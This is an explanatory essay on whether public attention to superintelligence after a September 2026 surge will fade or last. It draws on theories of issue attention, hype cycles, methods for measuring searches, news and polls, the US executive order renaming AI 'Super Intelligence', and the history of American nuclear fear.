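# Public attention to superintelligence: passing fad or lasting shift

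## What would make attention to superintelligence a fad or a lasting shift

Superintelligence means artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field. The definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 1998 included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among those fields. Since September 2026 the US federal government has also used the word as an official name for AI in general. Researchers have discussed superintelligence for decades, but the wider public has noticed it only in bursts. The largest burst came in September 2026, amid public warnings that AI could kill all or most people.

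How long such a burst of attention lasts matters because politicians seldom act on a problem unless voters press them, and voters press them about problems they still have in mind. Nuclear weapons, nanotechnology, climate change and Bitcoin all had periods of heavy press coverage and fared very differently afterwards. Social scientists have two well-known models of how such interest rises and falls, and a consultancy markets a third.

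### Attention, enthusiasm, concern and salience

People who say that a subject has "taken off" may mean any of four things. Attention is how much the press covers the subject and how much the public searches for it, reads about it and discusses it, regardless of anyone's opinion of it. Enthusiasm is the expectation that something good will come of it, such as an investor's hope of profit. Concern is how worried people say they are when a pollster asks about the subject by name. Salience is how often people name it unprompted, or rank it high, when asked which issues matter most.

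Pollution in the United States shows that people can stay concerned about an issue even as it becomes less salient to them. After a surge of environmental feeling around 1970, the research institute Resources for the Future reviewed a decade of polls. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, in the institute's magazine *Resources*, reported that pollution had largely vanished from the "biggest" problems people named in answer to open-ended questions. But from surveys that had repeated the same question over the years, the reviewers concluded that support for environmental protection was not merely a product of media excitement. According to *Public Opinion on the Environment*, also in *Resources*, concern had become universal by the 1990s, but most Americans had turned their attention elsewhere. In January 1996 only 12 percent put air and water pollution among the things that worried them most.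 A researcher would have needed to measure both salience and concern to see that environmentalism was not a fad even though most people's attention had moved on.

The same could easily happen with superintelligence. A person can sincerely tell a pollster that it frightens her, then not think about it until she is polled again.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

Pollution was also the test case for the best-known account of how public interest fades. In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the American economist Anthony Downs (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, the pre-problem stage, a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not. In the second, a dramatic series of events alarms the public, who are also euphorically confident that society can soon fix the problem. In the third, people gradually realise how much money a solution would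 take and what sacrifices large groups would have to make, since part of the problem usually comes from arrangements that benefit millions. Downs's example is the car, which makes smog but also gets people to work. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the subject, and others get bored. By then, a newer issue is usually entering its own period of alarm. In the fifth, the post-problem stage, the issue moves into a "twilight realm of lesser attention or spasmodic recurrences of interest".

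Downs wrote that an issue in the last stage of the cycle does not go back to where it began. Governments may have set up agencies and programmes while interest was high, and these almost always persist. The Office of Economic Opportunity, created during the 1960s "War on Poverty", was still running programmes after poverty had faded as a central issue. Problems that have been through the cycle therefore "almost always receive a higher average level of attention" than problems the public has yet to discover. That level could still be low, since undiscovered problems get hardly any attention, but the classic theory of fading interest does not predict a return to zero.

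Downs relied on his own impressions rather than counts. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) looked for the cycle in changes to the organisation of the US government. It counted every federal body that the government created, replaced or abolished between March 1933 and July 1982, 2,071 events in all, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had a clear peak decade. In five areas that allowed a before-and-after comparison, activity averaged 66 percent higher after the peak than before it. The government also created new bodies more often after the peak, so the rise did not come only from reorganising old ones.

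The result supports Downs, though not cleanly. Housing also peaked in the 1940s, but Peters and Hogwood left it out of the five. Their figures show 16 changes in housing in the seven years before the peak decade and 49 in the thirty-two years after it, which is a lower annual rate. Counting agencies also measures government activity, which reflects public attention only indirectly, though they found that organisational activity peaked at the same time as public concern or just after it.

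### Downs's conditions and superintelligence

Downs did not think every problem goes through the cycle. He wrote that those that do generally share three characteristics to some degree, and superintelligence fits some of them better than others.

The first is that most people suffer from the problem much less than a minority does, usually under 15 percent of the population, so nothing in daily life keeps the majority thinking about it. Superintelligence has no such minority, because the harm that people fear from it lies in the future and would fall on everyone. Daily life still doesn't remind people of the danger, and the effect may be even stronger than with poverty, because poor people can talk about poverty but superintelligence has not yet hurt anybody. People do already meet AI in the broad sense at work, and worry about superintelligence may last longer if they connect it to those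 everyday encounters.

AI closely fits Downs's second characteristic, that the suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. AI development frightens some people, but it enriches AI companies and their investors and is useful to many others. *The Latest Gartner Hype Cycle for Artificial Intelligence Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Gartner, 2026) reports that 17 percent of organisations have deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, and that more than 60 percent expect to within two years. Anyone who proposes to slow AI down is asking those organisations to give up something they have or expect to have soon. On Downs's account, alarm turns into discouragement when people discover that addressing a problem requires this kind of sacrifice.

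The third is that the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or has lost them. Superintelligence looks like an exception, since a machine that outthinks humanity and might destroy it is a very dramatic subject. Drama matters because much of the public consumes news "as a form of entertainment", according to a passage by Downs that Simonpoli (2023) quotes in a study guide for politics students. But Downs's own example suggests that the excitement may not last. Television showed the American city riots of the 1960s every night, and people paid attention to their causes, but much of that interest ended when the riots did. Warnings are less dramatic than riots and become less newsworthy with repetition, so superintelligence probably needs events to stay exciting.

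Lasting attention also depends partly on whether people have someone to blame. Simonpoli points out that people angry about climate change can blame the fossil fuel industry, whereas people angry about racism in America have no such small group to blame. People angry about superintelligence can blame the frontier labs, the few companies that build the most capable models, and the labs' chief executives are famous. That ought to help keep superintelligence in the news.

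A larger difference, outside the three conditions, is that AI is changing quickly and its abilities are growing. Downs held that public perception of most crises does not track changes in real conditions, which are usually far worse before the public notices than after. With AI, another startling result or accident can still happen after the public loses interest, and each one can start the second stage again.

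### Competition for limited space

Theories of this kind describe the burst of attention more fully than what follows. In *AIDS in the 1980s*, a study of news coverage, Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991) complained that scholars had mainly described the fleeting first wave of reporting and said little about coverage that persists. They contrasted "natural history" models, in which a problem moves through stages towards resolution or demise, with a rival view that focuses on competition.

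That view comes from the sociologists Hilgartner and Bosk (1988), in *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*. They treat public attention as a scarce resource. Newspapers, legislatures and other "public arenas" each have a finite "carrying capacity". A front page holds a few stories, and a committee can hold a limited number of hearings. Promoters of different problems compete for this space. Attention in one arena can increase attention in another, as when a hearing generates articles and the articles generate more hearings. (Repetition can also make a claim seem more plausible, whether or not it is true, in a chain reaction known as an availability cascade.) Limited space, rival problems and the need for sustained drama restrain this growth, so attention comes in waves, with the problem returning under new definitions.

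In the model, as Geels and Penna (2015) summarise it, problems fall into three tiers. A few have "celebrity status". A larger number get some attention because professionals, activists and interest groups work to keep them in public view. Most get little attention.

In Downs's cycle, people turn away because of something about the problem itself, chiefly the money and sacrifice needed to solve it. In Hilgartner and Bosk's model, a war or a bank failure can push superintelligence off the front page without changing anyone's opinion of it. A fall in coverage is then poor evidence that people have stopped believing the warnings. The middle tier also matters, because a subject with researchers, campaigners and officials whose jobs depend on it can drop out of the headlines and still be ready to return at the next opportunity, perhaps as a story about jobs or national security.

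### The hype cycle and its tests

Gartner's "hype cycle", first published in 1995, plots expectations for a technology over time. A technology trigger raises expectations to a "peak of inflated expectations", where, in Gartner's description, there is still more hype than proof. Early adopters then report poor performance and low returns, and the technology drops into the "trough of disillusionment". As users learn what it is good for, it climbs the "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". *Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) notes that this plateau is always higher than the starting point. Downs's cycle also ends at a higher level than it began.

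Three papers question whether real technologies follow Gartner's curve. *Scrutinizing Gartner's Hype Cycle Approach* (Steinert and Leifer, 2010) examined 46 energy technologies in Gartner's reports from 2003 to 2009, and checked three of them (tidal power, solar cells and a way of generating power from gasified coal) against counts of news articles and web searches. It strongly criticized Gartner's approach, noting that the company had no explicit mathematical model for placing technologies on the curve, and urged it to adopt one. *A simple interpretation of the growth of scientific/technological research impact* (2014) described the curve as hugely popular with corporate clients but said scholars had found scarcely any experimental support for it. *The Hype Cycle Model* (Dedehayir and Steinert, 2016) examined Gartner's databases and found that the reports did not fit the model consistently.

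In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles*, the investor Michael Mullany (2016) reviewed the yearly hype cycle charts. Some entries from 1995, such as object-oriented programming, had become too ordinary to remark on, and others had disappeared. *The Economist* (2024), in *Artificial intelligence is losing hype*, extended Mullany's work and estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go from innovation through excitement and despondency to widespread use. Of those that fall into the trough of despondency, about six in ten never recover. Cloud computing rose almost steadily without a bust, while enthusiasm for a 3D printer in every home boomed, then faded and has not returned.

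*Hype and Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* cites one contrary result, a 2020 study by Kaivo-Oja in which most of 151 emerging technologies followed the hype cycle's general shape through all five stages. The disagreement is not very surprising, because analysts use their judgment to place technologies on Gartner's chart, and researchers must then decide whether a technology that drops off it has failed or merely become routine. *The Economist*'s estimate of "maybe a fifth" is uncertain for the same reason. Still, most of the checks counted against the curve, so a slump in interest is not good evidence that a recovery will follow.

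The curve also tracks enthusiasm for products that companies buy, whereas much of the attention to superintelligence comes from people who don't want anyone to build it. Gartner expects companies to cancel more than 40 percent of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027, for reasons such as cost and unclear value. That could make executives less enthusiastic about AI without reducing the fear of superintelligence.

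### Four possible outcomes

After a peak, attention can return to its baseline (the ordinary level before the peak), settle at a raised baseline between the old level and the peak, come back in repeated waves, or stay on a plateau near the peak. Peters and Hogwood's counts of agency changes contain something like each of these patterns. Public works had 16 changes in the 1930s, 8 in the 1940s, and then 5, 1 and 0 in the next three decades. Natural resources fell from 28 in the 1930s to 9 in the 1950s, then climbed to 32 in the 1970s. Environmental policy rose from none to 11 in the 1960s and 22 in the 1970s. The data stop there, so no one could have told from them whether this was a plateau or the top of a spike. Observers of attention to superintelligence in December 2026, three months after its largest peak, are in much the same position.

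Defence is the most instructive of these cases because it can be read as either a fad or a lasting shift. The government made about two changes a year to its defence organisations before 1940, twenty-five a year in the 1940s, and three a year in the 1960s and 1970s. For those last two decades, activity stayed more than 50 percent above its pre-1940 level, though about 95 percent of the 1940s rise had gone. An observer therefore needs to compare later activity with both the old baseline and the peak, and can combine the two comparisons by calculating the share of the rise that was kept. News, searches, polls and laws need separate comparisons, since a subject can lose its place in the headlines, as pollution did, and keep its agencies and most of the public's sympathy.

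## How public attention to superintelligence is measured

### The share of the rise kept

To find how much of its rise a subject kept, subtract its earlier baseline from its later one, then divide by the distance between the earlier baseline and the peak:

share of the rise kept = (later baseline − earlier baseline) ÷ (peak − earlier baseline)

Suppose newspapers ran 10 articles a month about a subject before a scare, 100 in the month of the scare, and 25 a month once coverage had settled. Coverage rose by 90 articles a month, and 15 of those, or 17 percent of the increase, lasted. From the same figures, a sceptic can correctly say that 83 percent of the increase has disappeared, and a campaigner can correctly say that coverage is two and a half times what it was before the scare.

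A result of zero means that attention fell back to its level before the surge, and 100 percent means that it stayed at its peak. A negative result means that attention ended up lower than it was before the surge.

The answer also depends on whether the observer counts by the day or by the month. A burst that reaches 100 on its best day might average only 40 over its best month. With the same baselines of 10 and 25, the subject keeps 17 percent of its rise by the daily count and 50 percent by the monthly one. Records from the 1940s often give only monthly or yearly totals, while daily figures for 2026 are easy to get. Recent bursts will therefore look more fleeting than old ones unless the observer averages both over the same period.

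### Google searches

Google Trends, a free public tool, is the usual source for what people search for. As Google explains, it takes a sample of searches and divides the number for a term by all searches made in the same place and period. It then scales the results from 0 to 100, with the highest point at 100. *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, a 2025 paper on cleaning up the data, writes this as

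100 × (k/n) ÷ (K/N)

where k is the number of searches for the term among n searches in a given period, and K and N are the same two counts for the period in which the term had its largest share.

Dividing a subject's searches by all searches stops the growth of the internet from making every subject look more popular each year. But the figures do not show how many people searched, and every point on the graph is scaled to the highest, which is set to 100. In a lesson from the Google News Initiative, Google's programme for journalists, students look up veganism in 2017, note the date of the peak, and then widen the window to five years. The maximum is still 100, but it falls on a different date. A new record also lowers every earlier point. If a burst in 2026 is ten times as large as one in 2023, the earlier burst drops from 100 to 10, and an ordinary level that used to show as 4 drops below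 1.

This matters for baselines because Trends gives whole numbers, as *Utilizing Dynamic Time Warping for Pandemic Surveillance* (2025) notes. A baseline of 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 1.5, and a later level of 2 anything from 1.5 to 2.5, so interest might have stayed flat or grown as much as fivefold. The share of the rise that lasted is barely affected, since it is about 2 percent at most, but a claim that interest is at "twice its old level" would be close to meaningless. Downloading the quiet years separately avoids this problem, because Google then scales them to their own peak.

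Sampling adds another error because Google draws a new sample each day, so the same graph downloaded on different days shows different numbers. A zero means few searches rather than none. *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, a 2021 paper, compared repeated samples for two economic topics in the United States and Brazil. The correlation between two samples of the same data could be as low as 0.496 (identical samples would have a correlation of 1), and samples disagreed more for topics with fewer searches. Few people searched for superintelligence in most years, so its baseline is the least reliable part of its curve. *The Role of Time, Weather and Google Trends* (2020), a study of why people answer web surveys, dealt with this problem by averaging as many samples as possible for each date.

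Averaging doesn't help when Google changes its method. According to the 2025 paper on cleaning up the data, Myburgh found that a change to Google's sampling in January 2022 produced higher search volumes. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, so any comparison of interest in AI before and after ChatGPT is likely to include data from before and after the sampling change.

### News articles, page views and books

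The simplest news count is the number of articles in a database that contain a word. *Superintelligence* (Nerlich, 2024), a blog post on the word's history, reports a first uptick in the news database Nexis around 2014 and then a "virtually vertical rise" around 2022. These were raw counts, which can grow while a subject's share of the news shrinks, because databases add publications over time and news sites publish more than newspapers did. If a database holds 100 articles about superintelligence out of 100,000 one year, and 150 out of 200,000 a few years later, the count has risen by half but the share has fallen by a quarter.

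The remedy is to divide the number of articles that mention superintelligence by a total, usually all the articles in the same publications over the same period. This is easiest with a single newspaper, such as the *New York Times*, where researchers have tracked coverage of AI over decades. Dividing instead by the number of articles about AI shows whether superintelligence is taking up more of the discussion of AI, which could happen even while journalists lose interest in AI as a whole. Either way, an article that mentions superintelligence once in its last paragraph counts as much as a front-page story about it, unless researchers read the articles or search only headlines.

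Wikipedia page views come closer to measuring what readers wanted to know than news counts, which measure what editors chose to publish. Unlike Google's figures, page views are actual numbers of visits. In *The production of information in the attention economy*, Ciampaglia, Flammini and Menczer (2015) used page views to measure demand for information. They found that people create new Wikipedia content about a subject around the time when attention to it shifts, and that content created during the short spike in attention is more likely to attract readers than content created earlier or later. The main weakness of page views is that they are counted separately for each article. Someone worried about superintelligence may read the article on the concept, on Bostrom's book, on AI risk or on a company, so a count that covers only the first article will miss visits to the others.

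Books are better for tracking attention over long periods. Google's Ngram Viewer shows how often a word appears in millions of scanned books, year by year. Nerlich found that "superintelligence" rarely appeared until around 2014, the year Bostrom published a book with that title, and then its use rose sharply. The tool counts each book once, however many people read it. Books also take a year or more to write and publish, so book counts could not show how attention changed between September and December 2026.

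View counts on the social network X arrive within minutes, but they are the easiest figures to misread. X counts a view when a post appears on a user's screen, even if the user scrolls straight past, and someone who sees it on a phone and again on a laptop counts twice. X's ranking software determines much of what people see, so a change to that software can raise or lower the numbers without any change in what people care about. A view count also covers only one post. A warning with fifty million views was widely displayed, but with no earlier or later figure for comparison, nobody can calculate how much of the rise in attention lasted. Measuring that would require counting how many posts mention the subject each day.

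Candia and Uzzi (2020), in *The rising of collective forgetting and cultural selectivity*, call traces such as searches and citations indirect measures of attention because they are spillovers from conversation: people talk about something, and some of them then look it up or cite it. Different spillovers can be biased in different directions, so a rise that appears in searches, news and page views together is much better evidence of growing attention than a rise in any one of them.

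### Prompted and unprompted poll questions

Pollsters have to ask people what they think, because none of these counts shows it. They can ask a prompted question, which names the subject, such as "How worried are you about superintelligence?", or an unprompted one, which leaves people to name it themselves, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?"

Prompted survey questions measure concern, but they can't separate people who often worry about superintelligence from people who first thought about it when asked. The answers also depend on how the question describes the subject, so "AI smarter than all humans" and "advanced AI" will not produce the same level of worry.

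Unprompted questions measure salience. Most people name only one or two problems, so mentions of superintelligence can fall simply because another problem, such as prices, war or immigration, got worse. Pollsters must also sort the answers, and "computers taking over" might be counted under AI, technology or "other", depending on who does the sorting. The percentages are also small, so a doubling from one month to the next may be chance. If 2 percent of 1,000 people name AI, the true figure could easily be anywhere from about 1 to 3 percent.

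Some polls ask people to rank a list of issues. This method falls between prompted and unprompted questions, because the list reminds people that the subject exists but they still have to weigh it against others. Polls from late 2026 were worded very differently, and the same people could produce a figure of 70 percent on a prompted question and 3 percent on an unprompted one.

A vote on social media is not comparable to any of these measures. In September 2026, President Donald Trump asked his followers on Truth Social whether AI should be named "super intelligence" or "superior intelligence". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence". The vote was fifty times the size of an ordinary poll, but the voters were Trump followers who chose to take part, and they had no option to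 keep the old name.

### How quickly attention fades

A subject that loses most of its attention in a few weeks may be following the normal course of news, so it helps to know what the normal course is. Candia and other colleagues proposed a formula in 2019 that divides attention into two parts. "Communicative memory" is the attention that people pay to something because others are talking about it. "Cultural memory" is the attention that comes through records, such as books, articles and memorials. Talk fades quickly, but some of it leaves records behind, and those fade slowly. In the version that Candia and Uzzi give:

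S(t) = u(t) + v(t)

u(t) = N e^(−(p + r)t)

v(t) = N × r/(p + r − q) × [e^(−qt) − e^(−(p + r)t)]

S(t) is total attention at time t after the start, made up of a communicative part, u, and a cultural part, v. N is the attention at the start, when all of it is talk. Talk is forgotten at rate p and turns into records at rate r, and people stop consulting the records at rate q. The constant e, about 2.718, is used to describe things that shrink in proportion to their size.

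With invented values of N = 100 and yearly rates of p = 0.7, r = 0.1 and q = 0.05, attention falls to 52 after one year and to 12 after five, when talk accounts for only about 2 of the 12. After ten years attention is at 8, nearly all of it from records. The fraction of talk that turns into records is r/(p + r), here one eighth. For superintelligence, r would be the rate at which talk leads to things like books, university courses and government bodies, so a burst of attention that produced many of them should fade more slowly than one that produced only posts.

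Candia and colleagues tested the formula on citations of scientific papers and patents, and on online attention to songs, films and athletes' biographies. It describes average attention across many similar items, and Candia and Uzzi write that nobody can predict when a particular one will be remembered. The formula has no term for new events that revive attention, and such events keep happening with AI. It also has attention eventually falling to zero, although very slowly, so the formula alone cannot produce a permanently higher baseline.

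A formula for yearly changes in attention is too slow for news. According to *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022), which proposes a two-phase model and tests it on Wikipedia page views, such a formula does not suit day-to-day changes. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021) is a closer guide to the weeks after a burst of attention. It averaged 2,362 records of how often people mentioned a public figure after that person's death, and modelled the mentions as a constant plus a burst that shrinks as a power of time. The burst dropped below the constant after 14 days in the news and 18 on Twitter, and made up a quarter of all mentions after about five weeks.

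If attention to superintelligence behaved in the same way, most of a burst in September would have gone by the end of October, whatever its importance, so the fall itself would be little evidence either way. The attention remaining in December would be better evidence, but only when compared with the months before September, because the study treats the constant, the level at which mentions settle after a death, as something that public figures mostly build up while alive.

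Attention also moves on faster than it used to. In *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019) tracked the 50 most used hashtags on Twitter in a collection of about 43 billion tweets. A hashtag stayed in the top 50 for 17.5 hours on average in 2013 and 11.9 hours in 2016. Hashtags rose to their peaks and fell from them more steeply, but the peaks did not get higher. The researchers found a similar acceleration in a century of books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, and more recent Google searches and Reddit comments.

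Their explanation, a mathematical model, resembles Hilgartner and Bosk's account of problems competing for limited space. In the model, attention to a topic grows because people imitate each other, until they have seen so much of it that they get bored and newer topics take over. When people produce and consume content faster, each topic peaks at the same height but bores them sooner. The boredom wears off as people forget what they saw long ago, so an old topic can come back.

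Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues found hardly any of this acceleration in Wikipedia traffic or in citations of physics papers, and they suggest that popularity matters less in systems built around knowledge. Candia and Uzzi, though, found that physicists were forgetting papers faster as the literature grew. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues measured how sharply monthly citations rise and fall over about 25 years, whereas Candia and Uzzi measured how fast citations decline as a paper ages, for papers published from 1950 to 1999. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to assume that all kinds of attention have sped up in the same way. The evidence of acceleration is stronger for news and social media, where a quick fall in attention in 2026 is weaker evidence of a fad than an equally quick fall would have been in 1950.

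### The film and the executive order

All word counts rest on the assumption that people who use a word mean the same thing by it. That assumption has been wrong for "superintelligence" at least twice.

When Nerlich checked Google Trends in October 2024, the largest peak for the word "superintelligence" was still from 2020, when a comedy film called *Superintelligence* was released. Google Trends scales each graph to its highest point, so this one showed the interest prompted by Bostrom's book and by ChatGPT as a percentage of interest in the film. The related searches listed below the graph did not reveal the problem, since almost all of them concerned Bostrom's book. Someone who took the 2020 peak as a measure of concern about superintelligence would have concluded that the concern had passed before most people had heard of the idea. Google Trends also lets users choose a "topic" instead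 of a word, which can separate a film from a concept, but only as accurately as Google's software classifies each search.

The second problem is larger, and it began in the middle of the September 2026 burst. Trump proposed "super intelligence" as a new name for AI at the United Nations General Assembly, arguing that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. By 23 September, Croxton (2026) had explained in *'Super Intelligence'*, on the defence news site Defense One, that the president was trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence".

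*Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), by the law firm Wiley Rein, summarises a US executive order that requires federal departments and agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in letters, public statements, websites, reports and policy documents, to the "maximum extent permitted by law". The wording of existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants doesn't change. The order gives the new term the definition of AI already in US law: a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. That definition covers a program that recommends films, so a system can be called a superintelligence in federal usage without being smarter than any person.

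The order also gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition for Congress and to consider whether the new definition should replace the existing one for AI. No draft seems to have become public by early December, although Kratsios may have submitted one privately. The law covers the same systems as before until Congress passes a new definition.

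Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in early December that officials had mostly complied with the change of name, but that several large agencies were using both names. The State Department describes Pax Silica, a programme to secure the supply chain for AI, as its flagship effort on Super Intelligence, but uses "AI" four times further down the same page. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance "the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but half of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their descriptions. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, promised that Congress would use the new name only for a model that had reached, or was close to, superintelligence in the older sense.

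### Correcting a word count

The order led officials to use the term regularly in ways unrelated to machines surpassing people. On 4 October, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* on a new body under the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary as members. Each news story about it adds to the count of mentions. The White House also has a "super intelligence" competition for children.

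This error inflates the later baseline, and so the share of the rise that appears to have lasted. Suppose the count was 10 before the peak, 100 at the peak and 40 afterwards, but half of that 40 comes from federal usage. Using the raw figures, 33 percent of the rise appears to have lasted. Without the federal usage, the later level is 20 and the share is 11 percent. The peak may also need correcting, since Trump started using the name in September. Counts of "artificial intelligence" are too low, because federal documents have dropped the phrase. Measuring attention to AI in general now requires counting articles that use either name, with those that use both counted only once.

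A quick way to filter out official uses of the term is to count only the one-word spelling "superintelligence", which AI researchers and companies usually use, while the executive order uses two capitalised words. This misclassifies many uses. Newsweek's headline on Giella's article spells Trump's term as one word, and the mathematician Hannah Fry titled a podcast "super intelligence", in two words, two years before the order. Excluding articles that mention the executive order or the Super Intelligence Force removes more of the official usage, but it also removes articles about both subjects. Giella's article, for example, describes the rebranding and quotes a warning from Meta's chief AI officer about losing control of machines far smarter than humans.

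Reading a sample of articles is slower but more reliable. If an observer reads 200 articles drawn at random from a database of 1,000, and 60 percent concern AI that surpasses people, then about 600 of the 1,000 are relevant, give or take 70. Repeating this each month would show whether that share is changing. As a cross-check, the observer can count phrases the order did not affect, such as "AI extinction" or "AI takeover". If those counts fall while the count for "super intelligence" holds steady, the government's official use of the term is probably keeping it steady.

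Pollsters face the same problem. A question about "super intelligence" in December 2026 may make one person think of a machine that could end humanity and another think of the software a federal agency uses to sort its mail. Describing the technology in a few words is safer than relying on the name.

### Searches in the age of chatbots

Google Trends counts only Google searches, and many people now put their questions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude instead. Muir (2026), a newspaper columnist, argued in August in *There can be no doubting it now* that the search engine is dying. Muir writes that only 276 of every 1,000 searches now lead to a click on a result, partly because Google shows an AI-written answer at the top of the page. The column gives no source for the figure.

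Someone who types "what is superintelligence" into Google and reads the AI answer still counts in Google Trends but may never reach Wikipedia, so page views fall without a matching fall in searches. Someone who asks a chatbot instead is counted in neither. Chatbot companies have records of these questions, but outsiders have no equivalent of Google Trends for them. Muir adds that people who typed the same query into a search engine used to see broadly the same page, whereas a chatbot writes a new answer each time and leaves no public trace of it.

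Google Trends may understate interest in superintelligence as people take more of their questions to chatbots. It reports a topic's share of all searches, so its graph would barely change if searches on every topic moved to chatbots at the same rate. Searches about superintelligence probably move faster, because someone who wants an explanation has more reason to switch than someone looking for a shop's opening hours or a login page, and people interested in AI are likely to be among the heaviest users of chatbots. Suppose that 1,000 of every million searches concerned superintelligence, and that chatbots then took 30 percent of all searches but 60 percent of those about superintelligence. Google would be left with 400 out of 700,000, and the graph would drop by 43 percent even though people were as curious as before.

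Search figures are good for dating a burst of attention, since few people change their search habits in the week of a big news story. They are much less reliable for comparing 2026 with 2016. Low Google Trends figures in later years don't show that the public has lost interest unless polls or news counts support that conclusion.

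## Nuclear weapons, 1945 to 1991

Search engines and page views did not exist for most of the nuclear age, so the evidence of attention to nuclear war comes from polls, magazines, marches and novels. In *Fallout* (1998), the American historian Paul Boyer describes three waves of public fear in the United States, the first just after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, the second in the late 1950s and early 1960s, and the third in the early 1980s. Between the waves, most people stopped talking about the subject, though the weapons remained and were usually more numerous.

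### The scientists' fear campaign, 1945 to 1950

Americans imagined their own destruction almost at once. Two days after Hiroshima, the *Milwaukee Journal* printed a map of Milwaukee with rings showing how far the damage would have reached. Scientists, some of whom had worked on the bomb, tried to turn this fear into support for international control of atomic energy. The chemist Harold Urey opened a magazine article in January 1946 with "I write this to frighten you". The office manager of the Atomic Scientists of Chicago advised a speaker to "scare them a little". In 1947 *Reader's Digest* described an imaginary atomic explosion that left 389,101 New Yorkers dead or missing.

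International control never came, and in 1947 many of the scientists, tired of giving speeches, began to drop out. Boyer's earlier book *By the Bomb's Early Light*, as quoted by Kirkus Reviews, says that by 1950 the obsession had given way to "an interval of diminished cultural attention". The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, so interest was falling while the danger grew.

When President Truman approved work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, the public overwhelmingly backed him. Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and had helped lead the scientists' campaign to warn the public about the bomb, concluded that the campaign had backfired. He thought Americans had learned that the bomb was terrible but not that negotiation could reduce the danger, and so they wanted more bombs than anyone else had. Boyer largely accepts this, though he also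 blames Soviet policy and American anti-communism for the scientists' loss of influence. Either could have produced the same support for the hydrogen bomb without the scientists' campaign.

### Fallout and the missile crisis, 1954 to 1963

Fear returned when the weapons began to contaminate food. In 1954 American hydrogen bomb tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific and sickened Japanese fishermen 85 miles away. By 1959 radioactive strontium-90 was showing up in wheat and milk. *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984) reports that the number of articles about nuclear weapons in American periodicals surged in 1954. According to Physics Today's review of *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, the historian Spencer Weart also treats the 1954 tests, rather than Hiroshima, as the point when fear escalated dramatically. Scientific American's article on the same book puts the peak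 in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis.

In 1959, 64 percent of Americans listed "War (especially nuclear war)" as the country's most urgent problem, and 77 percent wanted to continue a temporary halt to nuclear testing. Two years later, after President Kennedy urged the public to prepare shelters, his administration handed out 35 million civil defence booklets. Women Strike for Peace, a movement that began in Washington, brought out 50,000 women in sixty cities. In Britain, the marches to and from the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston drew as many as 150,000 people, according to Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*.

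In September 1963 the US Senate ratified a treaty with the Soviet Union and Britain that banned all nuclear tests except underground ones. Public attention to nuclear weapons then collapsed. The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had attracted hundreds of delegates, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. The share of Americans who named war as the most urgent problem had fallen to 16 percent by 1965. In 1969 Gallup asked for the "two or three most important problems", and 2 percent mentioned nuclear war while 63 percent mentioned Vietnam.

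These polls somewhat exaggerate the fall, because the 1959 category covered all war and the 1969 one covered only nuclear war. But Boyer found the same drop in periodicals, films and activism. The drop came a little later abroad. Some 200,000 people joined Easter marches in thirteen countries in 1962, and half a million marched in twenty countries in 1964.

### Boyer's explanations for the silence

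Boyer rejects the explanation that attention fell because the danger had passed, since the United States carried out more nuclear tests in the five years after 1963 than in the five years before, and both superpowers went on improving their missiles. He also doubts two explanations that were popular when he wrote. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton held that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, which he called "psychic numbing". Others blamed the influence of the Pentagon and its contractors. Boyer objects that both the numbing and the influence were present all along, so they cannot explain why attention rose and fell.

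Boyer offers five explanations of his own, which should be tested in a similar way. A cause of the silence ought to have been in effect by early 1964, when the silence began, and to have weakened by about 1980, when it ended.

The evidence fits well with the explanation that public attention fell because people felt the risk had shrunk. Rabinowitch noticed the change of mood in January 1964 and attributed it to the 1963 test ban treaty, the end of the Cuban missile crisis and better relations with Moscow. More treaties followed in 1968 and 1972. Fear returned when arms control stalled in the late 1970s and relations with Moscow worsened.

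The loss of immediacy also coincides with the start of the decline in attention. Once the tests moved underground, television had no new mushroom clouds to show and parents had less reason to worry about fallout in milk. But the tests were still underground when people became frightened again in 1980, so the renewed fear evidently did not require fallout.

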